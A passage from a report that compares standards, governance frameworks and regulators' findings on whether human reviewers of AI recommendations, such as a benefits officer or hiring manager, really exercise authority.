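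These are design features, and an engineer can test whether each one works. They only partly support the capacity claim, because an officer with a working override field may still lack the time to read the file.

The clause on automation bias has one part on awareness and one on testing. Testing goes beyond Article 14, which only requires that overseers can remain aware of the bias. But the testing part shares a page with four other headings, so it must be short, and its public heading doesn't specify who takes the test, what errors they face or whether anyone can fail. Because the draft is written mainly for providers, the test may well be run before sale, on people the supplier recruits. A good result would then be weak evidence of how an officer performs with ninety seconds per claim and a supervisor watching her output.

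As in the Act itself, the draft's rules for remote biometric identification look stricter than the rest. They have headings on technically preventing the use of unreviewed matches, keeping reviewers independent and reviewers' competence. No heading elsewhere in the draft mentions independence, although an officer who knows a claim only from the AI's summary has much the same problem as a second reviewer who has seen the first reviewer's answer.

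The draft also has a clause on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including limits on the risk that may remain. For example, the provider could specify in its instructions that reviewers need a certain qualification. The welfare office would then have to find qualified reviewers and give them time to do the work.

### ISO/IEC TS 8200 and ISO/IEC 42105

Technical specification TS 8200, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers controllability, which is roughly whether something outside an AI system can change what it does. The 2023 draft, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, defines a controller as an authorised human "or another external agent" and "does not predetermine who or what is in charge of the controlling". Other software could therefore be the controller, and a system could be fully controllable without any person having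 the final say.

Even so, the vocabulary is useful for describing what a person can do. A control point is a part of the interface where someone can apply a control, such as the officer's override field. A span of control is the set of control points available for a particular purpose. The officer's span includes the recommendation on each claim but not the refusal threshold. A transfer of control passes control points from one controller to another, which the draft defines separately from using them. If the system passes a difficult claim to the officer, she has received control but has not yet used it. The draft also treats uncertainty during the handover as a separate problem, because she may not know what the system has already checked.

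TS 8200 has a clause on verification and validation, and according to its introduction, the effectiveness of control can be tested. The detailed methods are in the paid text, whose headings include functional testing and retrospective validation, with sample forms for recording the results. Functional testing can show that a stop button stops the system, but not whether a tired reviewer would press it. The specification is unlikely to cover reviewers' behavior in much detail, because it allows the controller to be software.

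ISO/IEC 42105, which extends TS 8200, should cover oversight in more detail. ISS's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a Serbian catalogue entry, gives its scope as guidance on "human control and monitoring of AI systems". The project began in August 2023, and a twelve-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025. DIN and BSI still list only that draft, so ISO and IEC have apparently not published the final standard. The text of its clauses is not public either. As guidance, it would recommend practices but set no requirements that an auditor could fail someone for missing. ISO has also registered an early-stage project that would set requirements for human-machine teaming when AI systems are in use.

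### Role assignments in ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI as a whole. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), requires top management to assign and communicate "responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles". Top management must also make someone responsible for keeping the management system in line with the standard and for reporting on its performance. Neither job involves reviewing individual claims. A separate control covers defining and allocating roles, but its wording is in a paid annex.

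An auditor could check most of this from job descriptions and internal announcements, which would be good evidence for the assignment claim. The standard touches on capacity by defining competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills "to achieve intended results", which demands more than attending a course. But the organisation chooses those results. If a welfare office chose "all claims processed within ten days", an officer who worked fast enough to meet that deadline would count as competent.

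The standard also includes monitoring and internal audits, but an office could audit whether the officer signed each claim without checking whether she should have signed it. The standard defines a control as any measure that maintains or changes a risk, and notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Human review is a control under this definition, so the warning applies to the officer's signature as much as to any software safeguard.

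CEN has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) records its publication in Slovenia in May 2026. Adoption does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions not aligned with the quality management system the Act requires, and has asked for a separate standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore not proof that a supplier's system meets Article 14.

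The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which lists outcomes for organisations to aim at. Under the framework's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations should document roles and lines of communication, train their staff, and distinguish the roles of people who work with AI systems from those of people who oversee them. They should also define, assess and document operators' proficiency and processes for human oversight.

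Under one item, which may go further, organisations should regularly assess the "effectiveness of existing controls". If the welfare office treats the officer's review as a control, it should find out whether the review works, which would require evidence about how the officer exercises authority or about outcomes. But the framework specifies no method or pass mark for assessing reviewers, and its users may choose the items that suit them.

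NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* recommends defining oversight roles, but an appendix says that how far people are "empowered and incentivized to challenge AI system output" needs further study. The appendix also suggests that data on how often and why people overrule deployed systems "may be useful to collect".

### The aviation agency's levels of AI

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, grades AI systems by their relationship to the human user. Level 0 covers information that does not feed into decisions. Level 1 is assistance, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* separates general assistance (1A) from cognitive assistance in decision-making (1B). Level 2 is human-AI teaming, and Level 3 is advanced automation. The user's authority shrinks as the level rises. In the 2024 version of the agency's concept paper, the user keeps full authority at Level 1 and in the "cooperation" half of Level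 2, but only partial authority in the "collaboration" half. The officer's system would be roughly Level 1B if it advised pilots instead of benefits offices.

The scheme is still changing. In 2026 EASA consulted on Issue 03 of the concept paper, which explores Level 3 operations where the human is remote or absent. EASA's regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers only Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace, and includes guidance on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this material to particular areas of aviation.

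Like the loop labels, a level records how much authority the designers intend a person to have. It does not measure her influence in practice, so it supports only the assignment claim. The human factors guidance addresses capacity, and EASA warns that simply placing a human in the loop "is not enough".

### What each document requires

The table compares the six documents. "Measured performance" refers only to reviewers' performance, although several of the documents also require tests of the AI system.

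| Document | Claims it addresses | Documents, training and design | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3 (draft) | Capacity, and perhaps exercise | All three: technical documentation, training material and four intervention functions | Testing for automation bias; criteria not public |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Capacity of a controller, who need not be human | Control points, handover design and test records | Tests of control; no known measure of reviewers |
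| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | Probably capacity | Guidance on control and monitoring; details not public | Not public |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assignment and some capacity | Assigned roles, competence and internal audits | Whatever the organisation chooses to measure |
| NIST framework | Assignment and capacity; outcome if users assess review as a control | Documented roles and oversight processes; training | Recommended in general terms, with no pass mark |
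| EASA levels and proposals | Assignment and capacity | Classification by level; human factors guidance | None in the levels themselves |

### What committee consensus is worth as evidence

These standards get their authority largely from the process used to write them. National standards bodies send experts to a committee, which drafts the text and opens it to comment. In Europe, anyone in a member country can comment during the public enquiry, even if they don't belong to the national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Member countries also vote. They had twelve weeks for a related JTC 21 draft, and Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner or liaison organisations that could also comment. The committee works through the comments, and a second, formal vote normally follows.

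ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with no sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned on any substantial issue. An ISO draft at the stage ISO/IEC 42105 has reached passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

JTC 21 has been using a shortened version of this process. In October 2025 its parent bodies allowed standards to be published after a positive enquiry vote, without the formal vote, and asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the drafts. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) describes these steps as exceptional measures to speed up delivery. They reduce the opportunities to object, though another vote probably wouldn't have shown whether reviewers notice errors.

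The public parts of these documents contain little evidence of any other kind. In the free previews of the TS 8200 and ISO/IEC 42001 drafts, nearly all the references are to other standards, mostly as sources for definitions. This is partly because standards are not meant to report experiments, and the committees may have discussed research that they did not cite. But readers usually cannot learn from a standard why its committee believes that a measure works.

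If engineers, auditors and trade unionists all accept a requirement for an override function, it is probably feasible and nobody has found a serious objection to it. Their agreement may be almost enough to justify requiring a design feature, but it is much weaker evidence that reviewers will catch errors, because people who run such systems seldom learn which approvals were wrong. A committee of experienced managers could sincerely agree that a two-hour course prevents automation bias when none of them has seen a result that could have shown otherwise.

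Negotiation may also favour requirements that are easy to meet. A supplier has much more reason to oppose a minimum catch rate (the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that reviewers correct) than another page of documentation, because its product might fail to reach the minimum. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that checklists built from Article 14 may fall short of the Act's aim of reducing risk.

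The committees' best defence is that standards often have to come before the evidence. The high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, and suppliers are designing products now. If JTC 21 waited for good trials of every measure, each supplier would invent its own version of oversight, and some would leave out the override field. Researchers also cannot measure how often reviewers correct a system unless it lets them correct it, so some requirements have to come before the research. Committees can revise a standard once better evidence arrives.

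This is convincing for design features and record-keeping, but less so for claims about how people perform, because revision only helps if somebody collects the evidence. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, and its *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves evaluations of the framework to future work. NIST's roadmap still lists both that evaluation and guidance on human-AI teaming as work to be done. A revision is under way, but the changes named in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) come from a July 2025 plan in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The item on defining oversight roles is under the framework's diversity heading, so it may move or change for reasons unrelated to whether it works.

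A harmonised standard may be especially hard to revise, because suppliers will have built products around it and will want to keep the presumption of conformity. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, but members can vote to confirm one without any new data on its effects. Revisions would have a stronger basis if standards required deployers to record what reviewers did in cases where the right answer later became known, because the next committee would then have evidence beyond its members' experience.

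## Frameworks built from theory and practitioners' experience

Some researchers and consultants have published their own frameworks for human authority over AI without waiting for the standards committees. They try to define what authority consists of more fully than the standards do, and one framework scores it out of 100. The frameworks are based mostly on earlier theory and the experience of people who run automated systems. This is a reasonable way to start on a new problem, but there is very little evidence so far that organisations which follow the frameworks make better decisions.

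### The Human Authority Index

The score comes from Chirgwin (2026), in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, a paper written mainly with mines and other heavy industry in mind. Researchers already measure workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them), but Chirgwin objects that nobody measures authority. An operator may see that a driverless truck is about to enter a closed area and still not know whether she is allowed to stop it.

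Chirgwin treats authority "not as a binary condition, but as an emergent system property", which results from how design, organisation and people interact. By this definition, a delegation order does not by itself give the benefits officer authority. How much she has depends on her screen, her workload and how her supervisor reacts when she disagrees with the AI.

The main text of the paper describes three dimensions. Decision Clarity is how well people understand who decides what and when they may step in. Cognitive Sustainability is whether operators can keep up with the demands of the work, over a shift and over a career. Psychosocial Safety covers whether they feel they have influence and can speak up without blame. An appendix adds Work Design, which is whether somebody planned the job to give people authority or just left them with whatever the machine could not do. Each dimension is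 worth 25 points, split among fourteen questions:

| Dimension | Item | What the assessor asks | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Clarity | Override capability | Can a person meaningfully override the output, by a documented and tested route? | 8 |
| | Decision ownership | Does a named person own the outcome, and who knows it? | 7 |
| | Escalation architecture | Has someone defined, tested and taken charge of escalation triggers in advance? | 6 |
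| | Explainability access | Does the accountable executive understand the system well enough to exercise judgement? | 4 |
| Cognitive Sustainability | Operational skill currency | Could operators step in effectively today if the system failed? | 10 |
| | Cognitive demand calibration | Has anyone assessed the mental load, and does it allow reliable decisions under pressure? | 8 |
| | Role integrity | Does the job need real expertise, or only monitoring? | 7 |
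| Psychosocial Safety | Agency and influence | Do operators feel that their decisions have consequences? | 7 |
| | Organisational safety climate | Can they raise concerns, override procedures and report errors without blame? | 7 |
| | Eudaimonic work quality | Does the work let them use and develop their abilities? | 6 |
| | Surveillance and monitoring integrity | Is the digital monitoring of workers reasonable, open and free of discrimination? | 5 |
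| Work Design | Task and authority allocation | Does the organisation explicitly assign to humans the decisions that need human judgement? | 10 |
| | Competency architecture | Do people have the training and means to use the authority they nominally hold? | 9 |
| | Interface and information design | Does the system show the right information at the right time? | 6 |

Most of these are good questions to ask about the officer's job. The one about skill is unusually demanding, because a three-year-old course certificate would not be enough to answer it. The question about decision ownership concerns the assignment claim, and most of the others concern the capacity claim. None of the fourteen covers how often operators correct the system when it is wrong, so a high score provides little evidence about the exercise claim and even less about outcomes.

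Some items also measure working conditions. The surveillance question reflects a 2026 New South Wales law on digital work systems, and Chirgwin suggests that a low mark may point to legal exposure. Close monitoring could well discourage an officer from overruling the AI, but intrusive monitoring and dull work are bad for employees even when they don't affect authority. A reader therefore can't tell from a single total whether an organisation has a problem with authority or is just an unpleasant place to work.

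In the main text, Chirgwin says that the index "remains a conceptual model", that its dimensions come from theoretical synthesis and practitioner experience, and that future research will need to validate it. The theory goes back decades. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle the difficult moments while eroding the skills they would need. But evidence that operators lose skills does not show that skill should get 10 points and override capability 8.

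The appendix, however, describes a "deployed assessment instrument". Both descriptions can be true, since organisations often use unvalidated questionnaires. Chirgwin does not report who has used the instrument, what they scored or whether anything changed afterwards, so its deployment is not evidence that the score measures authority.

Chirgwin illustrates two versions of a control room for driverless trucks at an open-pit mine, both constructed from publicly documented patterns. In the first, operators on twelve-hour shifts watch more than 20 trucks, face a stream of false alarms and say they feel like babysitters to the system. In the second, the screen shows why a truck has stopped and what the operator may do about it, 4 tiers of alarm replace the earlier 11 categories, and staff know that nobody will blame them for intervening in good faith. Near-miss reports rise by 34% after the redesign,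 but this figure is part of the illustration and not a result from an actual mine. Even at a real mine, such a rise would be ambiguous, because reports go up when people feel safer about reporting and also when there are more near misses.

### Why adding up the points can mislead

Suppose the welfare office applied the index to the officer's work and got full marks on everything except override capability, where it scored 0 out of 8. Its total would be 92 out of 100. A second office that earned three-quarters of the marks on every question would score 75. The first office would rank higher even though its officer cannot change any decision.

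An office with no working override would also lose marks elsewhere if officers noticed and stopped feeling that their decisions had consequences. But even if its marks for agency and role integrity fell to zero as well, its total would be 78, which is still higher than 75. Officers also might not notice. If the supervisor's software restored the AI's recommendation each time an officer changed it, without telling her, she could go on feeling influential for years.

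A sum lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. This is sensible when the things being added can partly replace each other, as when a clearer screen offsets a slightly heavier workload, but it is a poor fit for anything authority requires. Extra training does not make up for an override field that doesn't work, because the officer has no way to act on what she has learned. Chirgwin's own theory also suggests that a sum is a poor fit, since it describes authority as emerging from dimensions that interact, whereas in a sum each answer adds the same points regardless of the others.

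Assessors may adjust the weights to suit the setting, which helps up to a point. If they raise override capability from 8 points to 40 and shrink the rest in proportion, the office without an override drops from 92 to 60, while the other office stays at 75. But this also reduces operational skill from 10 points to about 6.5, so an office whose staff can no longer judge a claim unaided could score 93.5 instead of 90. No choice of weights can make two conditions worth more than half the points each. Adjustable weights also make organisations harder to compare, and make it easy for an organisation that assesses itself to improve its result.

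Multiplying the marks would fix the original problem, because a single zero would make the product zero. But it would be too strict, because an officer who found her work pointless would count as having no authority even if she overruled the AI every time it was wrong.

A better rule would probably set a minimum for each of the few necessary conditions and add up the remaining points only for organisations that meet every minimum. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight work roughly like this, since an overseer has to meet all of them. Someone would still have to set each minimum and check that it predicts how reviewers perform. Until then, an organisation that uses the index could publish all fourteen marks beside the total so that its board can see any zero. Chirgwin would also need to specify what earns a partial mark, because the appendix gives only the maximum for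 each question and two assessors could easily score the same office differently.

### Authority as a continuum

*Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025) also treats human authority as a matter of degree, but does not try to express it as a number. The framework, revised in March 2026, places each use of AI on three scales: who decides, how far the process runs without human involvement, and who answers for the outcome.

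The main argument for scales is that labels such as "human in the loop" can hide gradual change. The welfare office might start with software that only gathers documents, then add a summary, then a recommendation, and finally show officers the recommendation before they open the file. The officer is in the loop throughout, but her influence has probably shrunk at every step. Engin adds that the three scales can move separately and in either direction. Banks let systems run fraud checks with considerable autonomy but tightly limit what those systems may decide, and hospitals have often scaled back automated sepsis alerts after staff grew tired of them.

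Along the scales, Engin marks thresholds, which are points where the existing safeguards stop being enough and an organisation needs a different kind. There are four primary ones:

- **Verification to delegation:** people stop checking every output and check samples instead.
- **Process to outcome:** people trust the system because its results hold up, even though they no longer fully understand how it works.
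- **Information to authority:** the system moves from informing decisions to making some of them.
- **Individual to collective:** several AI systems interact, and people have to trust their combined behaviour.

Three secondary thresholds concern looser supervision, visibility to the public and influence on an organisation's strategy.

The first threshold matters most for the officer. Once her office has too many claims to check them all, Engin's advice includes statistically valid sampling and triggers that send unusual cases for full review. That may be good risk management, but the ICO's draft guidance rejects spot checks, so an office could follow this advice and still be making solely automated decisions.

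The officer with ninety seconds per claim is harder to place on the authority scale. Engin defines authority as "the legitimate entitlement to act or decide". In this account, an AI's credibility as a source of knowledge pushes authority towards the machine but is not itself part of authority. This definition is close to formal authority, which would put the officer at the human end of the scale, whereas her effective authority would put her near the machine end. Engin recognises that machines can sway people who keep the right to decide, but two assessors could still place the same office in very different positions.

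Engin's continuum is more precise than the ten levels of Parasuraman and colleagues only if someone can measure positions on it. Engin acknowledges that validated measures don't exist yet, and that nobody has tracked real deployments over time to see whether the framework holds. The thresholds are meant to give testable predictions of where safeguards will run into trouble. Researchers would have to say in advance where a threshold lies in a given office, because the prediction can't turn out wrong if they locate the threshold after the safeguards have failed. Engin says only that its position varies, with healthcare keeping full checks for longer than finance.

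### Layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm. They focus more on how several people divide the work than on how much authority one person has. Their framework grew out of a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2025, and the twenty authors come from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law.

One framework separates the task layer, which is the job itself with its AI system, users and organisation, from the oversight layer, where people monitor the task and intervene. Oversight often needs at least three layers of its own. In real-time oversight, an officer handling claims corrects a wrong refusal before it goes out. In systemic oversight, an analyst might notice that refusals for one illness have doubled and have the supplier retrain the system. In compliance oversight, someone responsible for legal duties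 might use claimants' complaints to insist on that retraining. One person can have several roles; the officer, for example, is both a user of the system and a real-time overseer.

This division addresses a weakness of case-by-case review. An officer who sees 20 claims a day has little chance of spotting a slight bias spread across thousands, however conscientious she is. But the division may also lead each person to assume that somebody else is watching.

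The framework also helps diagnose why oversight failed. To monitor well, overseers need to have the relevant information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the ability to act and a feasible action to take. Suppose the officer signs a refusal for lack of medical evidence when the consultant's letter was in the file. If the letter was on page 40 of a badly scanned document, she needs a better screen. If she read it but misunderstood its significance, she needs training. If she understood it but had no time to write up an override, neither a better screen nor training would help.

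Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting all this and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the template exposed a risk that neither of two formally designated overseers would take responsibility. But the framework's developers ran the exercise themselves and didn't compare the template with anything else, so an ordinary risk workshop might have found the same problem. They tested whether the template was practical, which is much easier to show than effectiveness as they define it, and they list how to evaluate whether oversight reduces harm as an open question.

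### Tracking and tracing

Philosophical work on this subject began with weapons. Campaigners and diplomats had widely accepted that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. They proposed two necessary conditions for such control and meant them to apply to civilian systems too.

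The first condition for meaningful human control is tracking, which requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts those reasons depend on. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. The paper's example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background. It labelled its photographs correctly but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

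Suppose the relevant reason for refusing a disability claim is a lack of medical evidence. Tracking then requires that the office would have paid the same claimant if the evidence had been there. The office could check this by adding a consultant's letter to a copy of a refused file and running it through the process again. If the claim is still refused, the process may be responding to something else, such as the length of the application.

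The test applies to the software and the people together, so an officer who catches what the AI missed can restore tracking. Tracking is therefore the closest any of these frameworks comes to the exercise claim, but the two differ because an office with a very accurate AI could pass the test even if the officer had contributed nothing.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In this case no one meets the condition, even though nobody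 intended any misuse.

In a welfare office, for example, the supplier's engineers could easily know that the system misreads scanned letters but assume the officers will catch the mistakes, while the officer knows that she answers for every decision but assumes the system reads the letters correctly. Putting her name on the decision letter corrects neither assumption. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would give operators a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty not to make that check unreasonably hard.

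Neither condition requires someone to approve each decision. A person who only presses a button when a light goes on can be in the loop without having meaningful control. A system may also be under meaningful control even when the responsible person is far away. On this theory, a welfare system with no reviewing officer could in principle be under meaningful control, whereas Canada's directive would forbid it at the higher levels no matter who understood the system.

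Meeting both conditions also does not guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet them, and so could an office that deliberately set its system to refuse valid claims.

The theory also leaves open whose reasons count. Baum and colleagues argue that the substance of meaningful control depends on the answer. They use a distinction that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later drew between proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, and distal ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to every pedestrian and still fail to follow its passenger's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. In the welfare office, the officer's immediate reason may be to clear today's queue, while the legislature created the benefit to support people who cannot work. A system that responds well to the first reason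 may respond badly to the second, and the tracking condition does not determine which should take priority.

Attempts to measure meaningful human control are at an early stage. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator where the automation silently steered towards a motorcycle, then asked them to rate how much they had felt in control, understood and responsible. The more the driver and the automation pulled against each other on the wheel, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. George and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence for their method, not as a general finding. The ratings measure drivers' experience of control, so they could be high even when the car is about to hit someone.

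### What practitioners' experience can and cannot show

Much of the detail in these frameworks comes from people who have seen automation fail, and their accounts deserve attention. A single well-described case can show that a failure is possible. Practitioners know that operators stop reacting to alarms when most are false, and that staff don't report near misses if they expect blame. A researcher who had never been in a control room might not think to look for either problem.

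Practitioners can also arrive at hypotheses that theory independently supports. Human Authority Architecture, a consultancy, argues that reviewers naturally pay less attention when an AI system is consistently accurate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, people also check less as their adviser improves, but they do so by choice. The consultancy offers no data for its claim, but the similarity to the model makes it more worth testing.

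Another strength is language that managers can use. *Decision Rights*, a working draft on organisational governance, distinguishes documented authority from enacted authority (who really decides). It proposes three ways to assess enacted authority that a manager could start using immediately: asking people, reading the decision logs, and watching a live decision to see whether a senior engineer overrules the person who is supposed to be in charge. Practitioners are also good judges of whether a framework is workable. Buiting (2026) presented a framework to practitioners in a master's thesis on delegating authority to AI agents. The results suggested that the framework was coherent but relied on organisational groundwork that was often only partly in place.

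Practitioners' experience cannot establish how common a problem is. According to *Decision Rights*, most organisations claim to have clear decision rights for AI and "few actually do". This may well be right, but the draft gives no count, and people who advise organisations on governance probably see a disproportionate number of badly governed ones.

Establishing cause is just as difficult. Chirgwin's improved control room has a new interface, fewer alarm categories, rotating duties and a fairer policy on blame. If a real mine made all these changes and accidents fell, its managers would not know which change had helped, or whether accidents had fallen by chance.

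Lessons from one field may also not apply in another. An operator who wrongly stops a truck usually finds out within minutes, but a benefits officer who wrongly refuses a claim may never find out, so practices that keep truck operators alert might not help her. Chirgwin accepts that healthcare, aviation and finance would each need their own investigation.

Asking more experts does not remove these limits. In *Trustworthy Hybrid Decision–Making*, Mantri and Sasikumar asked ten experts to rate a framework for regulating human-AI decisions, and the experts gave it 3.4 out of 5 for reliability and 3.6 for validity. The reliability score shows how reliable the experts expected the framework to be. Testing whether repeated assessments agree would require two people to assess the same system separately.

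### How openly the frameworks state their evidence

Human Authority Architecture makes the boldest claims. Its document *The Framework* promises "locked, auditable artifacts" and a named human owner for every consequential judgement. Its *AI Governance Framework* describes its tools as "pressure-tested" without explaining how they were tested or what would have counted as failing. A complete map of named owners would be decent evidence that every consequential judgement has an owner, but not that the artifacts are locked and auditable or that the tools were pressure-tested.

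The academic frameworks are much more candid, though their wording sometimes runs ahead of their evidence:

| Framework | Where it comes from | What its authors concede | Where the wording goes further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Authority Index | Theory and experience, mainly in mining | A conceptual model that still needs validation | A "deployed" instrument; the abstract says systems with clear human authority "exhibit greater resilience" |
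| Human-AI Governance | A synthesis of research and Engin's own governance work | No new data, validated measures or long-term tests | Calls the failures that motivated it "observed", with few details |
| Gaube and colleagues | An expert seminar and four worked cases | Nobody has settled how to evaluate effectiveness | Says that case studies "verified" the template, though they tested only its use |
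| Tracking and tracing | Philosophical argument | Necessary conditions that do not ensure good outcomes | Makes few empirical claims |
| *Decision Rights* | Management literature and reported failures | A working draft, subject to revision | Calls itself "directionally accurate" |
| Human Authority Architecture | Its founder's consulting approach | No limits stated alongside the claims | "Pressure-tested" and "enterprise-grade" |

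Engin is probably the most forthcoming about the missing evidence, naming it early in the paper as the framework's most significant limitation. Chirgwin's caveats, including that nobody has yet tested the index's scores against safety outcomes, are equally plain but come near the end. Chirgwin suggests that the index could help organisations comply with the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, but a compliance manager who reports a score to the board is unlikely to include those caveats.

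## Evidence from interviews, policy reviews and regulators' inquiries

The developers of these frameworks have seldom checked what reviewers do day to day. Regulators, parliamentary committees and researchers have started to find out by interviewing people and reading their procedures. One of the clearest findings comes from a regulator's inquiry into recruitment in the UK. Most employers in the inquiry thought their tools only supported managers' decisions, but the regulator concluded that many were probably leaving some decisions to the software.

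### The ICO's recruitment inquiry

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO gathered evidence from employers on how they use automated tools to hire people. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* gives the number of employers as "over 30", and *Making automated decisions during recruitment*, an article by the law firm Pannone Corporate, gives it as 37. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit or formally investigate them.

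The employers mostly used the tools early in hiring, for graduate schemes and jobs that attract many applicants. A typical tool scored each candidate's "fit" from a written application, a psychometric game or an interview transcript. Hiring managers then looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and chose by hand who went through. Most employers concluded that the tool only supported decisions, but the ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* says the evidence indicated that employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

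The ICO had two main grounds for this. First, employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on scores when there were many applications, though that alone doesn't prove that managers did so. Second, the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The second ground is more convincing because the evidence came from employers, who had good reason to present their managers as thorough.

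The ICO says in its executive summary that many employers are "likely" relying on solely automated decisions, but on its *Key findings* page it says only that some "may" have misjudged their tools. The mistake seems to have come up repeatedly among the thirty-odd employers, but the report does not give enough information to work out what share of them made it.

### One manager, three groups of candidates

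In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all of the scores. In practice she prioritises the green candidates, so her own judgement can affect what happens to them. She may open the answers of some amber candidates, and whether a human really decides about each one depends on whether she does. She glances at the red candidates and rejects them. The ICO says she has rubber-stamped these rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions.

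She has the formal authority to pass or reject anyone in all three groups, so the assignment claim is true for every candidate. She may also have the skill to judge them all, though not the time. But the exercise claim can be true only for the candidates whose answers she reads.

Her habit also limits which errors she can catch. She may well notice a weak candidate the tool has overrated, because that person appears in the green group, but she is likely to miss a strong candidate it has underrated, because she barely looks at the red group. Her review can therefore make the shortlist more selective, but it can't add anyone the tool has wrongly marked red. She is also unlikely to learn of these mistakes later, because she never sees how rejected candidates would have done in the job. Similarly, a benefits officer who scrutinised every recommended payment but accepted every recommended refusal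 without checking would prevent some overpayments and do nothing for claimants whom the AI had wrongly refused.

The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* similarly distinguishes between stages of one hiring process. A tool first rejects everyone below a pass mark with a pre-scripted email, then ranks the rest. Managers interview the highest scorers and reject the others by hand without considering every application. The ICO counts both sets of rejections as solely automated and the decisions after face-to-face interviews as human. The interviews are therefore evidence of human decision-making only for the applicants who were interviewed.

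By contrast, the ICO describes a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, has the CVs to hand, and then decides on each person. This would be expensive for a large employer. Another of the ICO's examples is a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At five minutes per application, reading them all would take about 833 hours, or more than five months of one person's full-time work. Employers use the tool largely to avoid that reading, and nearly all of the applications end in rejection, so it is unsurprising that the ICO found the tension between efficiency and human involvement most noticeable when employers were rejecting candidates.

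Because the employers mistakenly thought they were not making automated decisions, they had not put in place the safeguards that the law specifies for such decisions, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a more reassuring government survey, in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight at all. The survey covers many uses of AI besides decisions about people, so it does not directly contradict the recruitment inquiry. The employer in the red, amber and green case could also have answered in good faith that its managers check the outputs.

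The impact assessment also reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and infers that, because these systems keep some human involvement, true automated decision-making is rare. The recruitment inquiry undermines that inference, because if employers often apply the label wrongly, the 1% figure is too low.

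### What policies expect of the person in the loop

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and found in them much the same assumption that employers make, that a person who is present will exercise judgement. As Crick (2026) summarises the argument in *Human rights in the loop*, the policies often rely on people to perform functions that, on the empirical evidence, they cannot reliably perform, and so may give false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems. Green would shift the burden of proof to public agencies, which would need evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works before they could adopt an algorithm.

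A policy review like this is good evidence of what policies require, because anyone can check the same documents. The claim that people can't meet those requirements is only as strong as the other researchers' experiments it relies on. Even unreliable human review can be useful, for example if an officer catches a third of the wrong refusals without overturning too many correct decisions.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that institutions put people into automated processes for several reasons, not only to correct errors. The table applies five of their roles to the benefits officer. The evidence in the last column is this report's suggestion.

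| Role | What the officer would be there to do | What would show that she does it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Put right the AI's wrong recommendations | Her decisions on claims where the AI was wrong |
| Justificatory | Give proper reasons for a decision | Letters whose reasons match what is in the file |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision afterwards | A tribunal can question her, and she can explain what she did |
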